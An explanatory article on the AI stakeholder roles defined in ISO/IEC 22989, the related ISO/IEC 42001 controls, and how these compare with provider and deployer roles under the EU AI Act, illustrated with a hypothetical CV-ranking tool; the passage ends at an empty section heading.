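# AI stakeholder roles in ISO/IEC 22989 and responsibility along the AI value chain

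## The six roles in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989 is an international standard that defines basic terms in artificial intelligence (AI), such as "machine learning" and "neural network". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. The standard also defines six roles for the organisations and people involved with an AI system: provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authorities. Companies and auditors use these roles to describe the AI value chain, the organisations that contribute to making, supplying and using an AI system.

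The AI value chain often includes several organizations. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants may have bought it from one company, which pays another for access to a language model. If the ranking is unfair, each of the three can blame the others, and a rejected applicant may know only about the employer. Contracts, audit plans and laws are hard to write without agreed names for these parties, although the names do not settle who is responsible for the ranking.

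SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, wrote the standard, which ISO published in July 2022 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). Its use is voluntary unless a law, a contract or another standard refers to it. In June 2023 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved it unchanged as a European standard. National standards bodies had until December 2023 to adopt that text and withdraw any conflicting national standard, according to the foreword to CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023). ISO's catalogue (2022) still lists the 2022 edition as current, with two amendments in preparation, one on generative AI.

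ISO defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans have set. The definition does not require the system to learn from data, and the standard counts expert systems, which apply knowledge supplied by human specialists, as AI systems. An AI model is the trained component inside the system, without the interface, filters and other software around it. The six roles are defined in terms of AI systems, and the products and services that use them, rather than models themselves.

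### The roles one by one

The roles are described in clause 5.19, in the standard's chapter on AI concepts, rather than among the formal definitions in clause 3. A later standard, ISO/IEC 5339, repeats most of the roles and adds when in a system's life each party does its work. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) issued an identical edition of ISO/IEC 5339 as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications*.

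An **ISO provider** (clause 5.19.2) is an organisation that provides products or services using one or more AI systems. The prefix "ISO" distinguishes this role from the "provider" in the EU AI Act (the European Union's 2024 law on AI), which is roughly the company that markets a system or model under its own name. The ISO role has two sub-roles. A platform provider supplies services that other organisations can use to deliver their own AI products, while a product or service provider supplies something the end customer can use directly. *AI Personas*, a guide from the security-certification body HITRUST, makes the same distinction.

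An **ISO producer** (clause 5.19.3) designs, develops, tests and deploys AI products or services. Its sub-role is the developer, which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), citing clause 5.19.3.2, describes as an organisation "concerned with the development of AI services and products". Under ISO/IEC 5339, the producer's work covers the system's whole life, including the management decisions to start and retire it. The developer works before deployment and can be part of the producer's organisation or an outside contractor.

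An **ISO customer** (clause 5.19.4) uses an AI product or service itself or supplies it to its own users. Its sub-role is the user. A customer has a business relationship with the provider, such as a purchase or subscription, but a user doesn't need one. For example, when a hospital licenses a diagnostic tool, the hospital is the customer and a nurse who works with the tool is a user.

An **ISO partner** (clause 5.19.5) supports the others with services. The standard has four sub-roles for it:

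- a system integrator, which fits AI components into a larger system;
- a data provider, which collects or prepares data;
- an evaluator, which assesses how AI systems perform;
- an auditor, which examines the organisations that produce, provide or use them.

A data provider works mostly before deployment, but with machine learning it may continue to supply new data afterwards so that the producer can keep checking the system.

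An **ISO subject** (clause 5.19.6) is a person or organisation that an AI system affects. Data subjects are those whose data the system uses, and "other subjects" are any others it affects. A person or organisation can be an ISO subject without signing anything or even knowing about the system. The **relevant authorities** (clause 5.19.7) are policy makers, who set the legal requirements, and regulators, who apply and enforce them.

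The ISO provider and ISO producer roles overlap considerably. Both definitions concern products or services that use AI systems, and the producer's includes deploying them. For most commercial software, deploying is hard to tell apart from providing. In practice, the difference is who built the product. A reseller that licenses a finished tool and offers it by subscription is an ISO provider but not an ISO producer. A bank that builds a fraud detector for its own staff is an ISO producer and probably also an ISO provider, since ISO/IEC 5339 allows the customer to be a department of the provider's own organisation.

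Because a role attaches to an activity, one organisation can hold several roles at once, as happens in both worked cases in ISO/IEC 5339. In the first case, Fujitsu is the producer, developer and provider of a deep-learning application that looks for defects in ultrasonic scans of wind-turbine blades. The vendor of the ultrasonic scanner is the data provider, the blade manufacturer is the customer, and the manufacturer's quality inspectors are the users. The affected community includes people living near the turbines, whom a defective blade could endanger. In the second case, LivePerson, a chatbot company, builds language software for its clients' customer service. The client is also the data provider, because it collects the transcripts of earlier conversations.

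Consultants' summaries of clause 5.19 do not always match it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, refers to three "certifiable" roles, but the standard's contents list has six headings. The count most likely covers only those who make, supply or use AI and might seek certification, which an applicant or a regulator would have no reason to do. Pivot Point Security (2025) lists all six but treats "producer" and "developer" as two names for one role, and does the same with "customer" and "user". Merging producer and developer matters for responsibility, because it puts a contractor that only trains a model in the same role as the company that decided to build the product and put it on sale.

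### A recruitment tool as an example

Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to it over the internet. A software firm builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The firm buys old CVs and hiring records from a data contractor to tune and test the tool. An employer subscribes to the tool, and its recruiters invite the top-ranked applicants to an interview. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the roles are as follows.

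| Party | What it does | ISO roles |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model and sells access to it | ISO producer (developer); ISO provider (platform provider) |
| Software firm | Builds and sells the CV-ranking tool | ISO producer (developer); ISO provider (product or service provider); ISO customer of the model developer |
| Data contractor | Supplies old CVs and hiring records | ISO partner (data provider) |
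| Employer | Subscribes to the tool and ranks applicants with it | ISO customer; its recruiters are users |
| Applicants | Send in the CVs that the tool ranks | ISO subjects |
| Legislature; data-protection and equality regulators | Set and enforce the rules | Relevant authorities |

Some of these labels depend on details. The software firm combines somebody else's model with its own code, but "producer" fits it better than "system integrator" because it sells the result as its own product. It would be an integrator if the employer had hired it to connect the model to the employer's existing personnel system. If the employer hands over its own past hiring records to improve the rankings, it becomes a data provider as well, like the chatbot client. The people in the contractor's old CVs are data subjects even if they never apply to this employer or hear of the tool.

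### Role, duty and liability

Suppose the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and so ranks many women below equally qualified men. The software firm's role, duties and liability are distinct. Its role is ISO producer, because it designed and tested the tool. It may also have a duty, for instance to check the rankings for differences between men and women before selling the tool. Such a duty comes from a statute, a clause in the contract with the employer, or a standard that the firm has agreed to follow. The firm may also be liable, which means that a court or regulator can make it pay compensation or a penalty.

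These can easily occur separately. The firm can neglect its duty to test and, by luck, harm nobody, in which case there may be no one to compensate. In many legal systems, an employer can also be liable for indirect discrimination that it neither intended nor noticed. That liability depends on discrimination law and on the facts, such as what the employer did with the rankings, and hardly at all on whether the standard classes it as a "customer" or a "user".

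Clause 5.19 describes roles without imposing requirements on those who fill them, in keeping with the scope of ISO/IEC 22989, which is to establish terminology and describe concepts. For example, the definition of a producer includes testing its products, but it does not state that a producer "shall" test them, which is how ISO standards mark a requirement. The definition of relevant authorities comes closest to an exception, because their role is to make and enforce rules. However, their power to do so comes from national or European law, and the standard only describes it.

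ISO/IEC 5339 confirms this reading, because it takes over the roles but has to add the responsibilities separately, as lists of questions that each party should address. The data provider, here the contractor, should consider what biases the data contain and what anyone is doing about them. The customer, here the employer, should consider how far the tool automates the decision and who will evaluate it. These are recommendations, and they do not divide the work very sharply. The producer and the customer each get almost the same question about what is being done to assess and reduce risks, so each could reasonably suppose that the other is handling this. One question for regulators and policy makers is "Who is the responsible party". The possible answers include the provider, the customer and the user, so the roles identify candidates for responsibility but leave the choice among them open.

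Some commentators attach duties to the role names anyway. Schellman, an assessment firm, treats the ISO producer as part of the ISO provider's supply chain and concludes that "the Provider must ensure the Producer's practices are trustworthy". ISO/IEC 22989 does not impose this duty, though it may be good advice. Schellman cites Annex A.10 of another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

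ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, processes and records with which an organisation controls how it develops, provides or uses AI. Unlike a vocabulary, it is a standard that organisations can conform to, and outside auditors certify those that do. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System*. It takes its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, which gives the six roles some practical effect.

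Clause 4.1 requires that the organisation "shall determine its roles with respect to these AI systems", meaning the ones it develops, provides or uses. A note to the clause lists the six roles and refers to ISO/IEC 22989 for details, but its sub-roles differ slightly from those in that standard. Evaluators are partners in ISO/IEC 22989, whereas the note puts "testers and evaluators" under producers, together with designers, operators, deployers, procurers and several others. The note does not mention auditors. Both lists are open-ended, so there is no formal contradiction, but an outside laboratory that tests the CV-ranking tool could call itself a partner under ISO/IEC 22989 and a producer under the note. An organisation that declares its role would do well to state which list it has followed.

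The declared role affects the scope of the management system and the choice of controls, the measures that manage risks. The organisation must set and document the scope under clause 4.3, taking account of the circumstances it identified under clause 4.1. The scope can be a single part of a larger company. Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls, not all of which are compulsory. The organisation assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, compares its choice with Annex A, and writes a "statement of applicability" that gives reasons for what it has included and left out (clause 6.1.3). According to the note to clause 4.1, roles can determine which requirements and controls apply, and to what extent. The employer in the example could probably justify leaving out most of the controls on designing and building AI systems, but would find it much harder to justify leaving out those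 on using them responsibly.

For the value chain the important controls are the three in Annex A.10:

- **Allocating responsibilities (A.10.2).** The organisation ensures that it, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties have divided up the responsibilities in the life cycle of its AI system. The accompanying guidance in Annex B recommends documenting every party involved, with its role.
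- **Suppliers (A.10.3).** The organisation sets up a process to make sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. If a supplier's component does not perform as intended, or affects people in ways at odds with that approach, the guidance is to require corrective action from the supplier.
- **Customers (A.10.4).** The organisation takes account of its customers' needs and expectations, and should understand where its own responsibility ends and theirs begins.

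If the software firm applies these controls, it has to check that the developer's model suits a hiring tool, and should ask the developer for a correction if the model handles career gaps badly. It should also tell the employer what the employer needs to know to manage the remaining risk. One of the standard's examples is that a supplier should tell customers the limits of the domain for which a system is valid. If the firm had tested the rankings only for office jobs, for instance, it should tell an employer hiring warehouse staff.

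This improves on clause 5.19 because somebody now has to write down who does what. But the duties fall on the organisation that has adopted the standard, and the software firm's management system does not bind the model developer. A large customer can write corrective action into the contract, while a small firm that buys access on standard terms can only request it. If the developer declines, the small firm's realistic options are to add its own safeguards or change models.

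Even without the Annex A.10 controls, the firm would still have related obligations under the main body of the standard. Clause 8.1 requires every conforming organisation to control the outside products and services that matter to its management system. Clause 6.1.4 requires it to assess the possible consequences of its AI systems, including those of foreseeable misuse, for individuals, groups and society. This requirement helps the applicants most, since the arrangements between the companies otherwise leave them out. But the applicants have no right to see the result. The organisation can make it available to "relevant interested parties", and it defines who those are.

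A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore establishes less than a buyer might assume. It concerns how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular tool ranks people accurately or fairly. It covers only the declared scope, so a certificate for the software firm's customer-support chatbot would give the employer no information about the CV-ranking tool. A certified firm need not apply all 38 controls; its statement of applicability lists the ones it applies. The certificate also does not prove that the model developer or the employer has accepted the share of responsibility that the firm's documents assign to them.

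Legal liability is even less directly tied to these roles. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, a conforming organisation can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability for its role. Such evidence would not decide a dispute over the rankings, but it might help the firm by showing that it tested the tool and warned the employer, or hurt it by showing that it had identified the risk and sold the tool anyway. BSI, the British standards body, includes a general warning in its edition of EN ISO/IEC 22989 that complying with a standard does not give immunity from legal obligations.

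## Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act, compared with the ISO roles

The EU AI Act divides most of the responsibility for an AI system between a provider and a deployer. An **AI Act provider** develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that puts a system into service under its own name, even just for its own staff, is also an AI Act provider. A **deployer** uses an AI system under its authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. "Operator" covers both, as well as product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. These definitions are in Article 3, and the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change them.

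In the recruitment example, the software firm is the provider of the CV-ranking tool under the AI Act, and the employer is its deployer. The recruiters have no separate role because they use the tool under the employer's authority. The model developer is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, and providers of such models have their own set of duties.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Most of the Act's duties on providers and deployers concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. One of these areas is employment, which includes tools that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, so the CV-ranking tool is almost certainly high-risk.

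The provider's list of duties, which starts at Article 16, is much longer than the deployer's. Before it sells the tool, the software firm must assess and reduce the risks, examine its training and test data for bias, write technical documentation and instructions for use, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. It also needs a quality management system. It then checks that the tool meets the Act's requirements (a conformity assessment), adds the CE marking, and registers the tool in an EU database. The firm assesses a recruitment tool itself, because only biometric systems in Annex III can require assessment by an outside body. After the sale, it must monitor the tool, correct faults and report serious incidents.

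The employer's duties are mainly in Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell the software firm about risks it notices. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, but mostly for public bodies, companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers, so an ordinary private employer would not have to do one.

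These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the content of Articles 16 and 26.

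A grace period could delay the effect further. If the software firm puts the first copy of its tool on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling that tool without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. That may be difficult for a tool built on a language model, because developers often replace their models and a new model could well count as a significant change. Article 4 already requires providers and deployers to support their staff's "AI literacy". The Omnibus weakened this duty too, so they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

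### Legal events and activities

The ISO roles describe activities, while the Act's roles depend on events that it defines. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time, in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either directly to the deployer for first use or for the supplier's own use. The software firm is therefore an ISO producer from the day it starts designing the tool, but it becomes the AI Act provider only when it supplies the tool to someone else or starts using it.

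Because of this difference, no ISO role translates reliably into an AI Act role:

| ISO role | Nearest AI Act role | Where the match fails | Does the Act attach duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO provider | AI Act provider | It may sell another company's system, or only use one to deliver a service | Yes, but they depend on whether it is a provider, importer, distributor or deployer |
| ISO producer | AI Act provider | A contractor may build a system that another company sells under its own name | Yes, if it supplies or uses the system under its own name; a contractor has fewer |
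| ISO customer | Deployer | It may resell the system, use it privately, or change its purpose | Yes, if it uses the system professionally |
| ISO partner | None; some are third-party suppliers under Article 25(4) | The Act has no general role for integrators, data providers, evaluators or auditors | Some: suppliers need a written agreement, and officially designated assessment bodies have their own rules |
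| ISO subject | Affected person | ISO includes organisations, and people whose data helped to train the system | No, it gives them rights |
| Relevant authorities | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | ISO also includes the policy makers who write the law | Yes, to supervise and enforce |

The word "provider" causes the most confusion. An ISO provider need not have made the system or put its name on it. The software firm is a provider in both vocabularies. A company that resells the tool under the firm's name is still an ISO provider, but under the Act it is a distributor. A recruitment agency that uses the tool to draw up shortlists for its clients is also an ISO provider, because it sells a service that uses AI, but under the Act it is a deployer. If the agency's contract with the software firm makes "the provider" responsible for bias testing, the term means the firm under the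 Act but could mean the agency under ISO/IEC 22989. The contract needs to state which definition it uses.

"Deploy" is almost as confusing. An ISO producer's work includes deploying AI systems, in the usual software sense of releasing or installing them. The Act's deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and it may never have installed anything. An engineer at the software firm who reads that deployers must arrange human oversight could easily think the duty falls on the firm. The software meaning also appears in standards written for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management for AI Act providers, defines "deployer" as the Act does, but has a clause on "deployment, operation and monitoring" among the provider's tasks.

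### Importers, distributors and authorised representatives

Three of the Act's operators come from EU product law, and ISO/IEC 22989 has no separate role for any of them. An importer is based in the EU and places on the EU market a system that bears the name of a company based outside the EU. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes a system available on the EU market. An authorised representative is based in the EU and has a written mandate to carry out a provider's obligations on its behalf.

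If the software firm is American, a Dutch company that first brings the tool to the EU market under the firm's name is the importer, and a Spanish company that then resells it is a distributor. Before supplying the tool, the importer must check that the firm has done the conformity assessment and written the documentation. The distributor has less to check, such as whether the CE marking and instructions are included. The firm must also appoint an authorised representative, who keeps the documents available for the authorities.

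Both resellers are ISO providers, and also ISO customers of whoever supplied them. The Act has a separate importer role because the system crosses the border between the United States and the EU, which neither ISO label reflects. The authorised representative is closest to an ISO partner, because it works on another organisation's behalf, but it fits none of the partner's four sub-roles. A company that maps its suppliers by ISO role alone would therefore miss some parties with legal duties.

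### Applicants as affected persons

Article 3 does not define "affected person", although the Act uses the term and gives such people some rights. The most specific is the right to an explanation in Article 86. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them similarly seriously, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant would usually meet these conditions. The employer then has to explain clearly what part the system played in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

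The Article 86 right to an explanation gives applicants much more than the ISO subject role, which only records that the system affects them. But it covers fewer people. Someone whose old CV the data contractor sold to the software firm is an ISO subject, but has no right under Article 86, because nobody has made a decision about them. Data-protection law is a better route for that person. The right also applies only against the employer. If the tool marks down career gaps and the software firm never disclosed this, the employer can honestly explain the decision without mentioning it. The applicant can still complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, as can anyone with grounds to think the Act has been broken.

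Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because it is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed. But it depends on the tool being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Applicants therefore probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

### How another company becomes the provider

Article 25 deals with companies further down the value chain that change what they have bought. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the AI Act provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of Article 16, in three situations:

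- **Rebranding.** It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification.** It changes a high-risk system in a way that the original conformity assessment did not foresee, and the change affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The system must still be high-risk afterwards.
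- **New purpose.** It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The second is the hardest to apply. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. It is less clear whether the retailer would become the provider if it only extended the tool to all its vacancies, or used the vendor's own settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist.

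Whether a customer becomes a provider by adjusting the tool depends largely on what the vendor foresaw in its original assessment. Schnurr points out that this gives the vendor a strategic choice. It can assess the tool for a wide range of jobs and settings, so that customers can adjust it without becoming providers, or assess it narrowly, which saves the vendor work but leaves customers to carry out a new assessment when they change something. An employer would do well to ask what the assessment covers before buying.

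Once a new provider takes over, the first one stops being the provider of that specific system. ISO roles do not work this way, since an organisation can become a producer without anybody else ceasing to be one. The first provider still has to cooperate with the new one, and the Omnibus made this duty more precise. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a consolidated text with the amended passages marked, it includes:

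- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, for example for testing.

The first provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can do this with a sentence in its terms of use. Without such a sentence, the provider can still protect its trade secrets.

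Article 25(4) covers suppliers that were never the provider of the high-risk system. The provider and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added "AI model" to this list, so Article 25(4) now clearly covers the software firm's agreement with the model developer. It probably covers the data contractor's service too. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

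For the software firm, this is stronger than ISO/IEC 42001, which does not bind the developer, but the Act does not specify the agreement's contents in detail. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms.

### Ranking CVs with a general chatbot

Suppose the employer cancels its subscription to the CV-ranking tool and uses a general chatbot instead. Schnurr considers two versions of this case. In one, a company connects to the chatbot through its programming interface and builds a small recruiting tool that inserts the job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. He concludes that the new purpose alone makes the company the AI Act provider of a high-risk system under the third situation in Article 25, even though the company has not technically altered the chatbot.

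In the other version, the company gives all its staff a general assistant. The recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and experience. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems, which would be out of proportion to the risk. The concern is reasonable, but it also suits companies that sell general assistants, and Microsoft is among the CERRE members that supported the series.

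There is also a case for a low threshold. If the employer is not the provider of a high-risk system, probably nobody is, because the chatbot company did not put its product on the market for recruitment. An applicant ranked last by the chatbot would then have less protection than one ranked last by a purpose-built tool. It also seems odd to treat an employer differently because it saved its prompt as a template instead of typing it each time.

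The legal difficulty is in the words "modify the intended purpose". The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider has written in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A recruiter who pastes forty CVs into the chatbot and types "rank these" has written none of these. The Act's separate term for using a system outside its intended purpose, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", describes the recruiter's behaviour at least as well. I read the two definitions to mean that a regular, approved practice of ranking applicants with the chatbot is a new purpose, while a single recruiter's experiment is misuse, but the text does not settle the question.

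A system that summarises CVs could also avoid high-risk classification under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, however, and ranking candidates by how well they would do a job is very likely profiling.

Under ISO/IEC 22989, the employer is a customer of the chatbot company whether it builds the small recruiting tool or only writes prompts. Building the tool also makes it a producer, but writing prompts leaves its ISO role unchanged, even though its legal position may have changed. As a provider under the AI Act, it would have to document and assess a system whose inner workings it cannot see, perhaps without help from the chatbot company if that company has excluded high-risk uses. For most employers, buying a purpose-built tool would be cheaper.

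The Commission must issue guidelines that may clarify some of this. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* lists Article 25 and substantial modification among their subjects, and the Omnibus added the deployer's duties in Article 26. In June 2026, Schnurr still described the guidelines on Article 25 as forthcoming, and the Commission does not appear to have published them since.

### Combining the two vocabularies

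*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, by Delaram Golpayegani and three colleagues at Trinity College Dublin, presents a machine-readable vocabulary for describing AI systems and their risks. The vocabulary uses the Act's definitions where they exist and takes the rest from standards. "Provider", "deployer" and "operator" therefore come from Article 3 of the Act, while "developer", which the Act does not define, comes from ISO/IEC 22989.

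One test case is a hypothetical tool that watches students through their webcams during online exams. The record has separate entries for the tool's provider and its developer, though here they are the same company. The university is the deployer, the instructor is the user, and the student and anyone else in the room are subjects. The record works well because each term has one meaning and one source. It also keeps ISO distinctions that the Act lacks, such as the one between the company that sells a tool and a contractor that built it.

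The same researchers warn that the European standards written to support the Act may not use terms and definitions fully consistent with the Act's. This would matter because a company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the Commission has requested and then officially listed, can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, is in charge of the standards. It has a conflict to manage, because CEN-CENELEC's list of published AI documents, most of them adopted from ISO and IEC, includes EN ISO/IEC 22989, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

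JTC 21 has mostly avoided the problem with role names by setting the ISO definitions aside. Its draft on quality management defines "provider" and "deployer" in a separate group of "terms relating to the AI Act", using almost the same wording as Article 3. A note adds that a distributor, importer or deployer can sometimes count as a provider under Article 25. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a later draft, takes the same approach. Neither draft requires the reader to apply ISO/IEC 22989.

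This was in line with the position of the European Commission, which in its *General FAQ* prefers international standards only where they fit the Act. It gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of a standard whose goals and definitions do not. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC.

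The warning still partly applies to other terms. The draft quality management standard defines a substantial modification by its effect on "applicable regulatory requirements", which is broader than the Act's reference to its own high-risk requirements. The final standard has since been published, and BSI, the British standards body, sells it as *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026).

A company that follows both this standard and ISO/IEC 42001 will have two definitions of "provider", one from the Act and one from ISO/IEC 22989. JTC 21 is preparing a technical report with an overview of the key terms in its standards for the Act, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the report as purely informative. Until the two vocabularies converge, the simplest remedy is to record both roles for each system. The employer's entry for the CV-ranking tool would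 then read "ISO customer; AI Act deployer", and the employer would need to check the AI Act role whenever it changes how it uses the tool.

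## General-purpose models and the companies that build on them

A company can record its role correctly in both vocabularies and still carry too much or too little responsibility for what its product does. This is most likely with general-purpose AI models, which the AI Act defines as models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. One company trains such a model without knowing most of the uses that other companies will find for it.

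### Four tests of a good allocation

A party that is responsible for a risk should have some control over it, and should know about it or be able to find out. Both conditions date back to Aristotle's ethics. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor argue that a responsible party needs control and knowledge at the same time.

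Responsibility can also be assigned by cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whether or not they were to blame. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

The last test is that the allocation should leave no gaps. In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Under a good allocation, somebody is responsible even when the harm comes from several contributions that each look harmless.

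Suppose the CV-ranking tool's bias against career gaps has three causes. The language model slightly favours unbroken employment, the software firm instructs the model to look for steady career progression, and the employer interviews only the top ten applicants. Each is defensible on its own, but together they exclude many women who took time off to raise children.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows | What it can prevent most cheaply |
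|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, built-in safeguards, terms of access | How it trained the model, and how the model fails in general tests | Faults that would recur in every product built on the model |
| Software firm | Choice of model, instructions, scoring | The tool's purpose and its results on test CVs | Unfair rankings that show up in those tests |
| Employer | Cut-off, human review, whether to use the tool at all | Its vacancies, its applicants and whom it hires | Bad rejections that a recruiter could catch |

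No party comes first in every column. The software firm can address career gaps with the least effort. It can submit the same CVs with and without a gap, compare the scores and reword its instructions, which might take a few days. The developer would have to anticipate hiring among thousands of other uses. But if rewording doesn't help, the fault may lie in the model's training, which the developer controls. And a tool that passes the firm's tests can still exclude women if an employer sets a very strict cut-off, so making the firm solely responsible would not prevent every such exclusion.

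### The model supplier in ISO/IEC 22989

The ISO roles are defined in terms of AI systems, so none clearly fits a company that supplies only a model. The developer in the example is a platform provider because its customers reach the model through a service it runs. If it delivered the trained model as a file instead, "platform provider" would fit less well. The developer could still be an ISO producer and a product provider, but only if a model alone counts as an AI product. Otherwise the nearest role is ISO partner, but none of its four sub-roles includes supplying a model.

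The label therefore depends largely on how the company delivers its model. Delivery has some effect on control, since a company that runs the service can monitor its customers and cut them off, but it doesn't affect what the company knows about its own training data.

The planned amendment on generative AI, which creates new content such as text or images, does not solve this problem. ISO/IEC (2025) put the draft to a vote from August to November 2025. It defines an AI model as a "model used in an AI system", and a foundation model as an AI model that suits, or readily adapts to, a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is thus close to the AI Act's general-purpose model. The draft adds a passage on AI alignment to clause 5.18 and new clauses 5.20 to 5.24, but leaves the roles in clause 5.19 as they were in 2022. The amended standard would therefore define foundation models without having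 a separate term for their developers. Read literally, its definition of an AI model would also exclude any model that nobody has yet built into a system.

The amendment is probably late. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set a publication target of 26 October 2026. In June 2026 ISO still listed the draft at the stage after voting closes, and the European record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date. There is no sign of a revised draft. ISO/IEC (2025) registered a second amendment in October 2025 with no stated subject, so it could in principle revise the roles.

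### The AI Act's duties for model providers

The AI Act has a separate role for the model developer. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the authorities on request. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also give information to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The duties have applied since August 2025, while those for high-risk systems start later.

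The information for downstream providers matters most to the software firm. It must give the firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to meet its own duties. Annex XII sets a minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, its architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. The documentation for the authorities also covers the developer's methods for detecting bias in the data, but Annex XII does not mention these methods. The firm can argue that it needs this information to comply, and can try to include it in the written agreement that Article 25 requires, but the developer has an argument for refusing.

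*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines almost the same arrangement, a recruitment system that uses another company's model, without further training, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a checklist of questions. They conclude that the downstream provider is responsible for the system's compliance but may be unable to get the evidence it needs from the model provider. The employer then struggles to oversee the system, and the applicants bear the consequences. They have not yet tested the checklist empirically, so the paper is better evidence of where information could go missing than of how often it does.

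Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. This is a sensible use of the control and cost tests, because one developer can fix a dangerous capability once for everyone. These duties do little for job applicants, however, because the EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers focuses on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and an unfair CV-ranking tool is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

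### Changing the model or only the system

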